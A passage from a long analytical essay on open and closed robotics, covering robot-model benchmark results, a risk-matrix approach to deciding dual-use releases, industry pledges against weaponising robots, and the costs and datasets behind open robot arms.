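A team can also design the body and model together and then release the drawings and weights. Integration gives a company speed and coordination while it develops the robot, but the company needs one of the other reasons, usually the commercial one, to keep the results closed afterwards.

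### How far ahead the closed models are

This would matter less if open models were as good as closed ones. Google DeepMind's July 2026 results for Gemini Robotics 2, which Humanoid.guide collected from the company's charts, were strong for grippers but uneven for hands.

| Robot | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Franka Duo, two-fingered grippers | Precise insertion | 89.6% |
| | Sorting varied tools into kits | 78.9% |
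| | General picking and placing | 74.2% |
| Apollo 2, Inspire hands | Picking up from a shelf | 76.3% |
| | Picking up from a table | 68.4% |
| | Picking up from the floor | 45.7% |
| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Unscrewing a light bulb | 92% |
| | Tying a rubbish bag | 44% |
| | Closing a ziplock bag | 40% |
| | Screwing in a light bulb | 36% |
| | Using a dustpan | 32% |

The two light bulb results illustrate what is still difficult for robots. The hand only has to grip and turn a bulb to take it out, but to put one in it must first line up the thread, and a small error there ruins the attempt. Constantin (2026) likewise reported in *Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids* that the model's dexterity lagged behind its control of the whole body.

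Gemini Robotics 2.5 improved on this in November. Google DeepMind tested it on more than 200 tasks, including serving food with tongs, tying a bow on a gift box and transferring liquids with a pipette. News reports differ on the results. Dotson (2026), in *Google DeepMind releases new advanced robotics AI model*, gives success rates of 30% to 100%, depending on the task. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), reports that the success rate rose by 30% to 100% over the earlier baseline.

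These are very different claims. Under the second reading, a robot that used to succeed at a task 36% of the time would now succeed 47% to 72% of the time. That would be a large improvement in under four months, but the robot would still fail in more than a quarter of its attempts. In both reports, the new model was 20% to 30% faster.

The most practical result comes from working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, where Apollo 2 picked metal brackets out of bulk containers and put them into other containers in the order the line needed them. ER 2's family of planning models kept track of the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. The success rate was 96%, but Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials, how long they lasted or how fast the line was running, as 凤凰网 points out.

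The number of trials makes a big difference. If the robot succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, its long-run success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 80% to nearly 100%. If it succeeded in 960 of 1,000, the range would be roughly 95% to 97%. What counted as a success also matters. If the 96% refers to single brackets and errors are independent, the robot would fill a container of ten without a mistake only about two-thirds of the time.

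Google DeepMind mostly compares its VLAs with its own earlier ones, so neither set of results measures a lead over open models. The model card for the on-device version also compares it with its predecessor. After training on a robot that was new to it, the on-device model succeeded in 53.3% of trials on the SO-101 and 75.6% on a Dexmate robot, compared with 6.7% and 33.3% for its predecessor. The newer model is clearly much better, but a laboratory choosing between it and π0.5 would want to see both tested on the same arm, with the same examples.

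Ai and colleagues likewise compare π0.7 with Physical Intelligence's own specialised models, and in one case with people. The model folded a T-shirt using a type of robot on which it had never been trained to do laundry, and did as well as expert operators on their first attempts at steering that robot. This is impressive evidence that skills can transfer between bodies, but it doesn't show how well an open model would have done.

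Nvidia's public leaderboard, RoboLab-120, provides a shared test. Runway reports that Praxis-1 succeeded in 46.2% of 1,200 attempts there, ahead of FLUX 3 Action at 42.9%. Runway says that Praxis-1 beats every VLA with open weights, but a closed one may rank higher. Gemini Robotics 2 and π0.7 do not appear to have entered any independent trial that tested open and closed models on the same terms.

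ER 2 is easier to compare because any developer can send the same video to it and its competitors. In one test, a model must judge which of five stages a task has reached, so random guessing would score about 20% if the stages were equally common. Google reports that ER 2 scored 57.4%, higher than the rival models the company tested. Developers can run a similar comparison without joining a waiting list.

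## The case for deciding access release by release

Google DeepMind lets any developer use its planning model but keeps the models that move the robot for partners, so even a mostly closed company makes some decisions about access case by case. Ludovic Righetti, a roboticist at New York University, and Vincent Boulanin, who studies military AI at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, want universities and open projects to decide case by case too. In *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (2026), they accept that openness makes harmful uses of robots easier, but they would still keep it as the norm. They credit open research with much of the field's rapid progress and think that closing it indiscriminately would be very damaging.

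They complain that roboticists rarely ask, before publishing, how other people might use their work. In biology and nuclear research, regulations limit which experiments people may do and where, and sometimes whether they may publish the results. The preprint servers bioRxiv and medRxiv also screen papers for biosecurity and health risks before posting them. Robotics has no comparable check for papers or code, and most engineering students never study the problem.

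This gap worries the two researchers because robot weapons are much easier to make than nuclear or biological ones. In a shorter article for IEEE Spectrum, they conclude that harm from the misuse of open research is probably more likely in robotics than in those fields. That may be right, but a homemade armed drone usually endangers a few people, while an engineered pathogen could kill millions. Robotics could therefore need guidance without rules as strict as biology's, and the researchers don't ask for such strict rules.

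### How to score a release

The method comes from ordinary risk management. Before publishing, a team works out what could go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be.

The likelihood of misuse depends partly on the maturity and subject of the work. A tested software package takes less effort to misuse than a theoretical paper, and research on swarms offers more opportunities for misuse than research on surgical robots. The form of release also matters, because a public repository reaches more people than a paper behind a paywall, and a compiled library with few functions is harder to alter than source code. The team also has to consider how much skill a stranger would need, since even an expert may be unable to use badly documented code.

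Severity depends on who or what the misuse would harm, how wide an area it would affect, and whether the harm would happen once or repeatedly. It also matters whether the misuse would cause the harm directly or through a chain of later events.

The team can then accept the risk and publish, avoid it by pausing or withholding the work, mitigate it with safeguards, or transfer it by alerting colleagues or a government. "Transfer" is a slightly odd word for a warning because a government that receives one, unlike an insurer, hasn't agreed to take on the risk or act on it.

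A risk matrix is a common tool for deciding access. In an example from Righetti and Boulanin, the team rates a risk's likelihood and severity from 1 to 3 and multiplies the two scores.

| | Low severity (1) | Medium severity (2) | High severity (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low likelihood (1) | 1: low | 2: low | 3: medium |
| Medium likelihood (2) | 2: low | 4: medium | 6: high |
| High likelihood (3) | 3: medium | 6: high | 9: high |

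The caption doesn't match these labels. It puts scores of 1 to 3 in the low band, where a team may not need to act, although the matrix labels a 3 "medium". It also puts a 6 in both the medium band, which calls for safeguards, and the high band, which calls for drastic action. Four of the nine squares contain a 3 or a 6, so these inconsistencies could change a decision.

The labels in the squares seem better than the scores. Suppose each step up either scale is a tenfold increase, so that the chance of misuse is 0.1%, 1% or 10%, and the number of people hurt is 1, 10 or 100. A low chance of severe harm then means 0.1% × 100 = 0.1 expected injuries, and a medium chance of medium harm means 1% × 10 = 0.1. The two risks are equal, and the squares label both "medium", but the first scores 3 and the second scores 4, so under the caption only the second would need safeguards.

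### Three releases, scored twice

The scores below are illustrative. They show how a lenient and a strict reviewer might each apply the method to the same work.

| Release | Lenient reviewer (likelihood × severity) | Strict reviewer (likelihood × severity) |
|---|---|---|
| Policy for a table-top arm | 1 × 1 = 1, low | 2 × 1 = 2, low |
| Walking controller for a humanoid | 1 × 2 = 2, low | 2 × 3 = 6, high |
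| Vision-based drone navigation | 2 × 2 = 4, medium | 3 × 3 = 9, high |

Suppose the policy makes an SO-101 arm put cups in a rack. Anyone can download and run it, which makes misuse more likely, but a weak arm fixed to a table can't do much harm. Both reviewers would publish the policy. Their decision applies only to this policy, not to the general model the team may have fine-tuned to make it. Righetti and Boulanin warn that models that work on many robot bodies are increasingly "misuse-ready" because they take less engineering to adapt. The developer of the general model would have to consider its use on much stronger robots than the SO-101.

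The walking controller is harder to score. For a Reuters report in September 2026, Baptista reviewed more than 100 Chinese military notices, studies and other records. Baptista found that research on humanoids was accelerating, but found no evidence of an armed humanoid in an operational unit. The robots were still unreliable outside controlled demonstrations, and a robot with four legs, wheels or tracks would usually be cheaper for simple missions. A lenient reviewer could reasonably conclude that few people would misuse a walking controller today.

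But the team can't recall the controller later, and one analyst told Baptista that humanoids could well be practical on the battlefield in five to ten years. A strict reviewer who thinks about the next decade therefore gives a score of 6. A reviewer in between, who considers misuse unlikely but very serious, gets 1 × 3 = 3. That reviewer would publish freely under the caption but add safeguards under the matrix. Reviewers may also disagree about what counts as misuse. The US Army has its own competition for military humanoids, and Righetti and Boulanin say that military use isn't necessarily harmful.

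Drone navigation software could foreseeably be used for surveillance and air strikes. A strict reviewer would give a score of 9 to a finished package that anyone can install on a cheap drone. A lenient reviewer might object that an attacker would still have to add a weapon and a way of choosing targets, and that most users would inspect bridges or look for missing hikers. The matrix doesn't account for such benefits, so the team has to weigh them separately. It also doesn't account for what is already public. If a good free package exists, withholding another protects almost nobody, but both score 9 unless the reviewer counts only the harm the new release would add.

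A sensible reviewer could have badly misjudged the work behind Mini Cheetah, a robot that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology presented in 2019. Shortly before the presentation, Ben Katz described the robot's motor units in a master's thesis. He had decided not to manufacture the motors because he thought there would be no market, but within six months, he told Martina of Reuters, Chinese companies were selling copies online. He also says that the dimensions of Unitree's popular Go robots match Mini Cheetah's almost "to the millimeter". In 2019, reviewers would probably have rated a student's thesis about motors as low-risk, but robots of this kind have since carried weapons. Reviewers would probably have underestimated the benefits as well. Katz thinks robotics advanced a lot because these motors became easy to buy, and none of the American researchers Reuters interviewed wanted to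 keep such work secret.

Righetti and Boulanin acknowledge that the scores are partly subjective. They recommend that people with different interests, including people whom misuse might harm, discuss the scores, and that the team explain its reasons publicly. This would expose weak arguments, but a two-person laboratory may not have time for it. They don't report testing whether separate teams would give the same release the same score.

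### Measures between publishing and secrecy

The simplest way to reduce the risk of a release is to leave something out. The developer can do this alone, and nobody can copy files that the developer never published. Righetti and Boulanin cite a paper on AI drug discovery whose authors discussed its dual-use risk but withheld problematic details. A drone team could do the same by publishing its algorithm and test results without its tuned settings. But other researchers need those settings to repeat the experiment, and the team may send them to a well-known professor who asks while leaving a student at an unknown college without a reply.

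A developer can also release a version that does less. This works best when the missing ability is hard to restore. A user can remove a drone's speed limit by deleting one line of open code, but getting a policy trained only on indoor flights to fly outdoors requires collecting data and fine-tuning it. Manufacturers of closed robots can enforce limits more firmly. Boston Dynamics' *Spot® Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2025) mention a separate research licence for customers who want to program the four-legged robot joint by joint. The company warns them that the robot may then behave unexpectedly. A student without a grant may be unable to pay for this access.

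Staged release gives the developer time to watch for misuse before publishing the next part. OpenAI had the resources to study GPT-2 for nine months, but a small robotics laboratory may see little more than a download count, from which it can't learn how people are using the release. The developer also can't undo a stage that turns out to be a mistake. The delay does outsiders little harm if everyone waits equally, but more if the developer's friends get the files first.

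Some safeguards go into the robot itself, such as geofencing, which stops it from operating outside a permitted area. The manufacturer has to run these safeguards, and they last only as long as the owner can't change the code, so they work better with locked firmware. But locking the firmware takes away much of what researchers want from an open robot.

A more ambitious approach would require people to prove their identity through a trusted source and state how they plan to use sensitive code or data before downloading it. Hugging Face already lets developers approve requests for a model one by one. Righetti and Boulanin suggest that professional bodies, such as the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society, define risk levels similar to the biosafety levels used in laboratories. Low-risk work would need no check, medium-risk work a partial check, and high-risk work further safeguards. Mainstream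 journals and repositories would refuse work classed as "unacceptable".

They compare these checks to the gene-synthesis screening that Palma cites in favour of checks on physical goods. Palma's argument is stronger here, because a supplier can refuse the next order for DNA, but a single careless or dishonest user can pass downloaded weights to anyone. Identity checks on files can still deter casual misusers and give investigators a list of names. The checks suit recordings of private homes particularly well, because having even somewhat fewer viewers protects the people in them.

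These checks would probably hurt researchers without a well-known institution most. A volunteer with a hundred requests can quickly approve an MIT email address, but may ignore a self-taught engineer with a free account. The organisers could reduce this unfairness by accepting any verified identity, answering within a fixed time and hearing appeals, but this would require paid staff. Righetti and Boulanin also worry that laboratories, companies or governments could use the checks as an excuse to close their research, and want clear rules against this.

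### Licences that forbid weapons

A licence can let people copy a design freely but forbid them to use it in a weapon. It costs almost nothing to write and applies to every copy. But the developer has to enforce it, which means finding the offender and perhaps suing in another country. A university might manage this, but an independent developer probably couldn't. Righetti and Boulanin point out that a licence would at least give developers grounds to refuse updates or blacklist an offender, though they concede that it might be too weak a legal basis for holding anyone accountable.

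Such a licence also fails to meet the usual definition of open hardware. ROS has a similar difficulty. *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized*, a statement from Open Robotics, which then maintained ROS, says that ROS's permissive licences make it "difficult, if not impossible" to keep the software out of weapons. Open Robotics could only refuse to help people who build them.

A company that sells and services robots has more influence. Under Boston Dynamics' terms, a customer who uses Spot as a weapon, or intentionally uses it to harm or intimidate a person or animal, voids the warranty. Losing the warranty might deter a warehouse owner but is unlikely to deter an army. Opening or altering the robot also voids the warranty, so the terms discourage independent inspection too.

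### The 2022 pledge

Open Robotics published its statement to explain why it had joined five manufacturers in publicly pledging, on 6 October 2022, not to weaponise general-purpose robots. The five were Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Boston Dynamics, Clearpath Robotics and Unitree. Robert Playter, then chief executive of Boston Dynamics, said in Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* (2022) that the company was worried about individuals putting makeshift weapons on robots they had bought, and that the public had to be able to trust the technology.

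In *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized*, a letter published by ANYbotics, the companies that signed it promised not to arm their advanced mobile robots or the software that runs them, and not to support others who did. They also promised to review customers' plans "when possible" and to explore technical ways to reduce the risk. They did not object to existing technologies that governments use for defence and law enforcement. The letter provides for no inspections, penalties or deadlines, so a company that broke its promise would mainly risk its reputation.

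The words "when possible" are an important qualification. Two months earlier, a robot that looked like Unitree's Go1 had carried a rocket launcher at a Russian arms fair. Unitree told the South China Morning Post that its products were for civilians and that it couldn't trace the robot, and it blamed resellers.

Armed Unitree robots have appeared several times since the pledge. According to Martina, US Marines attached a rocket launcher to a Go1 in an exercise in September 2023, and Chinese state television has shown a modified Unitree B1 firing an assault rifle. Newsio (2024) reported that after footage of armed robot dogs in a Chinese exercise with Cambodia appeared in May 2024, a Unitree manager said the company had learnt about it from the internet and couldn't control what buyers did. In *China's newest robotic wolf climbs rocks, and carries heavy loads*, Udinmwen (2026) describes a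 newer wheeled model, the AS2-W, and says an armed version had appeared in military drills in Mongolia. DW found that one widely shared video, of a Unitree "robot squad" attacking a target, was AI-generated.

These reports don't show that Unitree armed any of the robots itself, but the evidence about its customers is more troubling. Kharon, a research firm, found from procurement records and other documents that Unitree had sold technology to universities that had supplied equipment to Chinese military units. A serious review of customers should have found that history, although the universities may have wanted the robots for civilian research. Reviewing every buyer would be a large job, since Unitree sold more than 18,000 four-legged robots in 2025, according to Martina. The Pentagon added Unitree to its list of Chinese military companies in June 2026, but Unitree maintains that its robots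 are for civilian use.

Boston Dynamics has tried to turn part of the pledge into law by supporting a Massachusetts bill that would ban the manufacture, sale and use of armed robots, with criminal penalties and a right for victims to sue. Mintz's *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics* (2026) reports that the state's House of Representatives passed the bill 155 to 1, and that it was before a Senate committee in July 2026. The bill exempts federal defence work and the National Guard, and lets police use robots in some emergencies. It would give victims of a homemade armed robot a legal remedy that the pledge can't, but armies could still arm the robots they buy. California's governor vetoed a similar bill in 2024 because he thought it restricted the police too much.

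The pledge also leaves out most uses that don't involve weapons. In August 2026, the US immigration enforcement agency ICE announced plans to spend $1 million to $2 million on Spot robots for inspecting dangerous places (Popa, 2026, *ICE wants a fleet of Boston Dynamics robot dogs*). This was a purchasing forecast, not yet a contract. An unarmed inspection robot doesn't break the pledge, though some people will object to ICE having such robots at all. Righetti and Boulanin call efforts like the pledge "very narrow in scope" and want roboticists to discuss which other uses they should refuse to support.

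### The roadmap

Agreeing on such red lines is one of four parts of Righetti and Boulanin's roadmap, and they expect it to be difficult. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014 and agreed on some general principles in 2019, but they still disagree widely about what to prohibit. The two researchers therefore suggest that individual laboratories and companies start by writing down which uses of their own work they won't accept.

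Universities would also teach dual-use risks and cybersecurity in ordinary robotics courses, so that students consider misuse while they design a robot, and not only in a separate ethics class. Most teachers would need training first. A university could start without waiting for anyone else, and the teaching wouldn't restrict access to anything.

The roadmap would also reward researchers for assessing risks. Funders could require an assessment with each application, journals could review assessments as part of a paper, and professional societies could provide checklists and give awards. Universities that already have ethics boards and compliance staff could meet a requirement most easily. A short checklist would be more realistic for a small laboratory or a hobbyist, with a longer review only for work like drone navigation.

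The remaining part, moderation, includes the identity checks and the screening of papers before publication. It also includes a less controversial proposal to keep a systematic record of real cases of misuse, including which technology people used, where and for what. The IEEE society's committee on responsible robotics could run it. The record should come before the identity checks, because a reviewer who rates the likelihood of misuse from 1 to 3 now has to rely mostly on news reports and guesswork. A good record would show which kinds of release people misuse and whether they needed the open files to do it.

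## Does openness speed up research and widen access?

Righetti and Boulanin favor keeping openness as the norm, partly because they credit it with much of robotics' rapid progress. Palma and the founders of Physical Intelligence share that belief. Roboticists have shared many files, but it is much harder to establish how the field would have progressed if they hadn't.

Openness speeds up research if a laboratory finishes a project sooner with a published design, dataset or model than it would have without it. It widens access if people who previously couldn't take part in research now do. Later work that uses such a release supports either claim only if the people who did the work had no equally good alternative.

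Suppose a student downloads π0.5 and teaches a robot to fold towels within two weeks. If the only alternative was to record 10,000 hours of demonstrations, the release made the project possible. But if a company would have let the student fine-tune a closed model for a few hundred dollars, the release saved only that money and the effort of requesting access. Download counts can't distinguish these cases. Nvidia reports more than 15 million downloads of its open dataset of real and simulated robot movements, but nobody knows how many led to a finished project.

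### Prices and datasets at LeRobot

The most detailed figures concern LeRobot, Hugging Face's free robot-learning software. *LeRobot* (Cadene, Alibert and colleagues, 2026) gives approximate prices for the open robots the software supports, based on published parts lists.

| Robot | Type | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| SO-100 or SO-101 | Desktop arm | €225 (€550 for a two-armed version) |
| LeKiwi | Small arm on wheels | €230 |
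| HopeJR-Arm | Humanoid arm and hand | €500 |
| Koch v1.1 | Desktop arm | €670 (€1,346 for a two-armed version) |
| ALOHA | Two-armed research robot | €21,000 |

By September 2025, more than 2,200 contributors had shared over 16,000 datasets in LeRobot's format. More than half of the datasets came from SO-100 and SO-101 arms.

Newer counts are much higher, but they cover robotics datasets in general, while the figure of 16,000 covers one format, so they don't form a single trend. Hugging Face (2026) reported in March that the number of robotics datasets on its site had risen from 1,145 in 2024 to 26,991 in 2025. Robotics had become the site's largest category of data, far ahead of text generation, which had about 5,000 datasets. Hugging Face's *The physical-AI data loop* (2026) reports about 60,000 robotics datasets by the middle of 2026.

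Many of these datasets are also poorly documented. In *MolmoAct2*, Fang, Duan and colleagues (2026) found recordings whose task description was "lerobot_test" or "Test run". Cadene's team counted 2,370 datasets that didn't name the robot.

The figures also don't show who the contributors are. Some may be hobbyists who could not have afforded a research robot, while others may be university researchers who already had one. To show that access has widened, someone would have to ask contributors whether they had worked with robots before.

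### Cheap arms and large datasets

The counts for individual robots show a large difference between the cheap open arms and the Franka Panda, whose design is closed.

| | SO-100 and SO-101 | Franka Panda |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 9,126 | 588 |
| Episodes | 136,809 | 926,776 |
| Episodes per dataset | 15 | 1,576 |
| Downloads | 598,283 | 1,878,395 |
| Downloads per dataset | 66 | 3,195 |

The open arms have almost 16 times as many datasets, but the Panda has nearly seven times as many episodes and three times as many downloads. Cadene and colleagues attribute the Panda's lead to large, centrally organised research projects, which often use such arms. DROID is one example. A few of these projects raise the Panda's averages a lot, so a typical Panda dataset probably has far fewer than 1,576 episodes.

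Open data therefore doesn't depend on open hardware, which seems to help more with the number of people who record anything at all.

The large projects have probably sped up research too. Open X-Embodiment pooled recordings from 21 institutions. In IBM's *The data gap that's holding back robotics*, Karl Pertsch, who worked on the project, describes a robot that had no Coke cans in its own training data but could pick one up after its model also learned from other robots' recordings that included them. He says open-source researchers now use the collection by default for large-scale work.

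Recordings from cheap arms are still a small part of the largest training mixtures. *RoboJEPA* (2026) describes a model trained on 23 datasets containing 2.87 million recordings, of which 21,500 (less than 1%) came from the SO-101. One collection from AgiBot's two-armed robots supplied 7,951 of the 15,022 hours of video, so a single company that publishes its data can add far more than thousands of hobbyists.

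### What the small datasets are worth

Small datasets may still be useful because they come from many different desks, rooms and cameras. Shukor, Aubakirova and colleagues (2025) tested this at Hugging Face in *SmolVLA*, using 481 community datasets containing about 22,900 episodes. They trained a small VLA on these recordings, then fine-tuned it on 50 demonstrations of each of three tasks with an SO-100 arm. For comparison, they fine-tuned a second copy that had not been trained on the community recordings.

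| Task | Without community data | With community data |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up a cube and placing it in a box | 80% | 75% |
| Stacking cubes | 40% | 90% |
| Sorting cubes by colour | 35% | 70% |
| Average | 51.7% | 78.3% |

The scores include partial credit, such as half a point for grasping the cube. The improvement is large, and the community recordings are the likely cause because the two copies had the same design and fine-tuning. But the second copy had no earlier robot training, so the test doesn't show whether hobbyists' recordings are better or worse than the same number from a professional laboratory.

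It also tests the effect of the data, not of openness, since the same recordings would have trained the model equally well if Hugging Face had kept them private. Openness helped at an earlier step by letting the team use hundreds of strangers' datasets without negotiating for each one.

However, using them took considerable work. Shukor's team had to sort the camera views by hand, because a camera labelled "laptop" might look from above, from the side or from the robot's wrist. Fang's team removed damaged files, test runs, datasets with unsuitable licences and recordings that an automatic scoring system rated as poor. It kept 1,222 datasets from 377 users, with 38,059 episodes and about 184 hours of recordings. The team has published this cleaned collection, which saves time by letting the next group skip most of that work, although nobody has measured how much time.

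### The price of a ten-robot teaching laboratory

Price matters most when a university needs many robots at once. The developer of 3we argues in *Open Robotics in the Age of Embodied AI* that buying ten robots at $1,200 each requires a grant proposal, while buying ten at $500 each is an ordinary purchase.

Commercial arms can cost much more than either. *OpenEAI-Platform* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives a range of $7,000 to over $40,000 for a group that includes the Franka FR3 and the UR5e, a common industrial arm. *VILAS* (An, Khezam and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete set-up built for about $8,000 around the Fairino FR5, a $4,000 industrial arm, and gives a price of about $33,000 for a ready-made ALOHA kit.

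| Robot | Published design? | Price of one | Price of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| SO-101 | Yes | €225 | €2,250 |
| ALOHA, from parts | Yes | €21,000 | €210,000 |
| ALOHA, as a kit | Yes | $33,000 | $330,000 |
| Fairino FR5 with gripper, cameras and steering arm | No | $8,000 | $80,000 |
| Commercial research arm | No | $7,000 to over $40,000 | $70,000 to over $400,000 |

The total for the SO-101 could be too low. According to Nvidia's *LeRobot* course, people usually build or buy it as a pair, with one arm that the student moves by hand and another that copies it. If €225 buys only one arm, ten pairs would cost about €4,500, plus cameras and computers. Even so, a university could equip the whole class for less than the price of one commercial research arm.

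The ALOHA comparison also needs adjusting, because ALOHA has two working arms and An's set-up has one. A second Fairino arm, gripper and steering arm would add about $6,000, bringing the total to roughly $14,000. That is still less than half the price of the ALOHA kit, even though ALOHA's design is open and Fairino's is not.

Students can't learn everything on the cheapest robot, the SO-101. Zhang's team estimates that it can lift about half a kilogram and reach 41 centimetres. It has five joints besides the gripper, so it can't approach an object from every angle. It is good for learning how to record demonstrations and train a policy, but a group that wants to study heavy lifting or precise assembly will need a stronger or more precise arm.

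### ROS and the PR2 loans

ROS is the longest-running example of reuse in robotics. Before shared middleware, a new research group often had to write the software that connected its cameras, motors and programs before it could start on its research question. With ROS, it could build on other people's packages for mapping or planning. Few people doubt that this saved time, but researchers would probably have developed another shared system eventually, since Player was already available in 2000.

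In 2010, Willow Garage lent PR2 robots to 11 research teams. The robots were worth $4.4 million at their later list price of $400,000 each. In return, the teams agreed to share the software they wrote. Because every team had the same robot and middleware, a program written in Munich could run in Berkeley with few changes.

Research with Berkeley's PR2 contributed to today's robot models. Sergey Levine, Chelsea Finn and their colleagues used the robot to train a single neural network that converted camera images directly into motor commands. Levine and Finn later helped found Physical Intelligence, whose π0 does something similar on a much larger scale. They might have done the same research with another arm, though, so π0 might exist even without the loan.

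The programme also did little to widen access. Its recipients included MIT, Stanford and Berkeley, which were already leading robotics centres. A less famous university could download ROS for free but still had to pay $400,000 for the robot.

### Mini Cheetah and Unitree

The link between MIT's Mini Cheetah and Unitree's robots is more contested. MIT published the Mini Cheetah's control software in 2019, but Ben Katz's evidence of copying concerns only the robot's motors and dimensions.

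That evidence makes it plausible that Unitree copied or adapted parts of the design. It doesn't show that Unitree used MIT's software, and outsiders can't easily check because the company keeps its factory controllers closed. Unitree was already building legged robots before MIT presented Mini Cheetah in 2019. Its founder, Wang Xingxing, had built an electric four-legged robot as a student in Shanghai, and the company introduced its first commercial model, Laikago, in 2017. MIT's work may still have helped Unitree make a cheaper or better robot sooner.

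The motors are better evidence of wider access, because other companies made them into an ordinary product that laboratories could buy. Those companies did not have to share their improvements.

### From OpenVLA, π0 and GR00T to the models of 2026

The papers on recent VLAs usually list what they reuse, so these links are easier to check. OpenVLA's weights came out in 2024, those of π0 in February 2025, and those of GR00T N1, Nvidia's model for humanoids, in March 2025. Some teams have reused the weights of such models, while others have taken only data or methods.

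An and colleagues fine-tuned the released weights of π0, π0.5 and GR00T N1.6, a later version of Nvidia's model, on the same demonstrations of a robot picking grapes. The recordings used to train π0 would have cost roughly $500,000, an estimated figure more than 60 times the cost of the team's robot, so a small university group could hardly have trained such a model itself. Physical Intelligence's new hosted service could now spare a similar group that expense, but it didn't exist when An's team did this work.

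Fang and colleagues, at the Allen Institute for AI and several universities, mostly reused existing data and methods. They trained their model, MolmoAct2, on DROID, parts of Open X-Embodiment and the cleaned SO-100 and SO-101 recordings. Like π0, it uses flow matching to produce movements. The team also needed a tokenizer, a program that converts movements into tokens. One with published weights already existed, but its developers hadn't fully specified the data behind it, so Fang's team repeated the work, training and publishing a new one.

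Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, relied much more on its own data. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a model trained on more than 100,000 hours of recordings that people made with handheld grippers. The grippers follow UMI, a design that university researchers published in 2024. Open robot datasets, including DROID, made up only about 5% of the examples in the second stage of training and none in the first. The model also uses flow matching, but it doesn't start from the weights of OpenVLA, π0 or GR00T.

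Xiaomi's model starts instead from Qwen3-VL, an open image-and-text model from Alibaba. Zhang's team also built its VLA on a Qwen model, and the teams of Fang and Shukor used Qwen models to rewrite poor task descriptions. Hugging Face counts more than 113,000 models derived from the Qwen family, most of them unrelated to robots. For several of these robotics teams, a general model was at least as important a starting point as an earlier robot model. A university would have found it very hard to replace Qwen, but Xiaomi trains its own language models and could probably have managed without it.

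Xiaomi published its model on 5 August 2026, so other laboratories can now adapt it. According to TechNode's *Xiaomi open-sources embodied-AI foundation model Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), the release covers the steps from training on real robots to deployment, along with code for benchmark tests. TechNode doesn't list the 100,000 hours of recordings used in the first stage of training among the published items. Without those recordings, other laboratories can't repeat that stage.

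### Is it the openness or the price?

Many of the benefits people credit to open robots could come from low prices. Many laboratories use Unitree's G1, a closed robot that went on sale in 2024 from $16,000. Most of them need a robot they can afford and control, but don't need its design drawings.

The LeRobot dataset counts also suggest that openness isn't the main attraction. The Koch arm is open, but it costs about three times as much as an SO-101 and has 849 datasets. ALOHA is also open but has only 334, fewer than the 588 for the Franka Panda, whose design is closed. Price isn't the only other difference, though. Hugging Face helped design the SO arms and promotes them, which must account for some of their popularity.

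MolmoAct2 is perhaps the best example of open research that uses cheap, closed hardware. Fang's team published the model's weights, training code and data. The team recorded 720 hours of new demonstrations with pairs of YAM arms, in a set-up that cost less than $6,000. Zhang and colleagues describe YAM as one of several affordable arms that manufacturers deliver as black boxes, with only high-level controls.

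However, openness can itself lower the price. Anyone may make and sell an SO-101, so a seller who charges too much will lose customers to another. Similarly, Katz's motors became cheap because he had published enough for others to copy them. A closed manufacturer can also sell cheaply, as Unitree does, but its customers have less protection if it later raises the price.

Some research also needs an open robot, whatever its price. To study how a motor's response affects a VLA, a team must be able to change that response. Zhang's team designed a six-jointed arm for this kind of work, which costs about $790 to make. Using the same policy, the arm did better than two commercial arms on four tasks, though the team ran the tests itself. As of June 2026, the team had not released the files but promised to do so once its paper was accepted.

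### Who can use what others publish

A parts list leaves out the cost of labour. If a technician costing €30 an hour needed eight hours to print, assemble and calibrate an SO-101, ten arms would require €2,400 of labour, slightly more than the €2,250 for parts. A well-funded group can avoid this work by buying the arms ready-made. A poorer group has to find the time, a printer and someone who can work out why a joint shakes.

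Either an open or a proprietary robot can be easier to get repaired. The owner of an open arm can print a replacement for a broken bracket that afternoon instead of sending the arm away for weeks. But a commercial arm usually comes with a warranty and a support line, whereas the volunteers behind an open design may no longer be working on it.

Computing power is harder to share than a design. When Cadene's team ran π0 on a 2021 MacBook Pro, it couldn't produce its next movements within five seconds. On an RTX 4090, a powerful graphics card, it took about a fifth of a second. The much smaller SmolVLA needed about two seconds on the laptop's main processor and 0.7 seconds on its graphics processor. Small models like SmolVLA probably widen access more than larger ones that most people can download but can't run.

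Training costs far more than running a model. The first stage of robot training for MolmoAct2 took about 5,760 processor-hours on H100s, which are made for large AI models. At $3 an hour, that would cost about $17,000, several times the price of the ten SO-101 arms. A funded laboratory could afford this, but most hobbyists could not. Hugging Face generally argues that open models make computing power less important, but it acknowledges that the gap between large closed companies and open developers still limits what open developers can do.

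The gap in data is also large. *Survey* (2026), a blog post that AI agents appear to have compiled, found about 1,248 hours of public recordings, some simulated, from SO-100 and SO-101 arms in August 2026. Xiaomi had about 80 times as much for one model. Open data gives small groups much more than they could record alone, but it hasn't put them on equal terms with large companies.

### Separating openness from everything else

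None of this evidence compares an open release with an otherwise identical closed one. Shukor's comparison isolates the effect of extra training data, and Cadene's figures are counts of robots, datasets and downloads. In the histories of ROS, Mini Cheetah and the VLAs, price, timing and the quality of the work changed along with access.

A developer could run such a test fairly easily. It could invite laboratories to apply for a new model, then give the weights to a randomly chosen half and free hosted access to the rest. After a year, it could compare how many projects each group had finished, how long they took and whether others had built on them. For hardware, a university could give some classes an open arm and others a closed arm of the same price and strength, and record how much time each class lost to assembly and repairs.

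## Does openness let others reproduce results?

Palma argues that outsiders cannot confirm a company's results if it releases none of its weights, data or training code. How true this is depends on what "confirm" means. A laboratory can run the same model on the same test to see whether it gets the same score. It can rebuild the robot and its surroundings elsewhere and repeat the trials. Or it can test whether a conclusion, such as "π0.5 is better than GR00T", also holds for other robots, tasks and rooms. Published files make it much easier to rerun a model, but they help less with testing whether a conclusion holds generally.

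### Running the same model again

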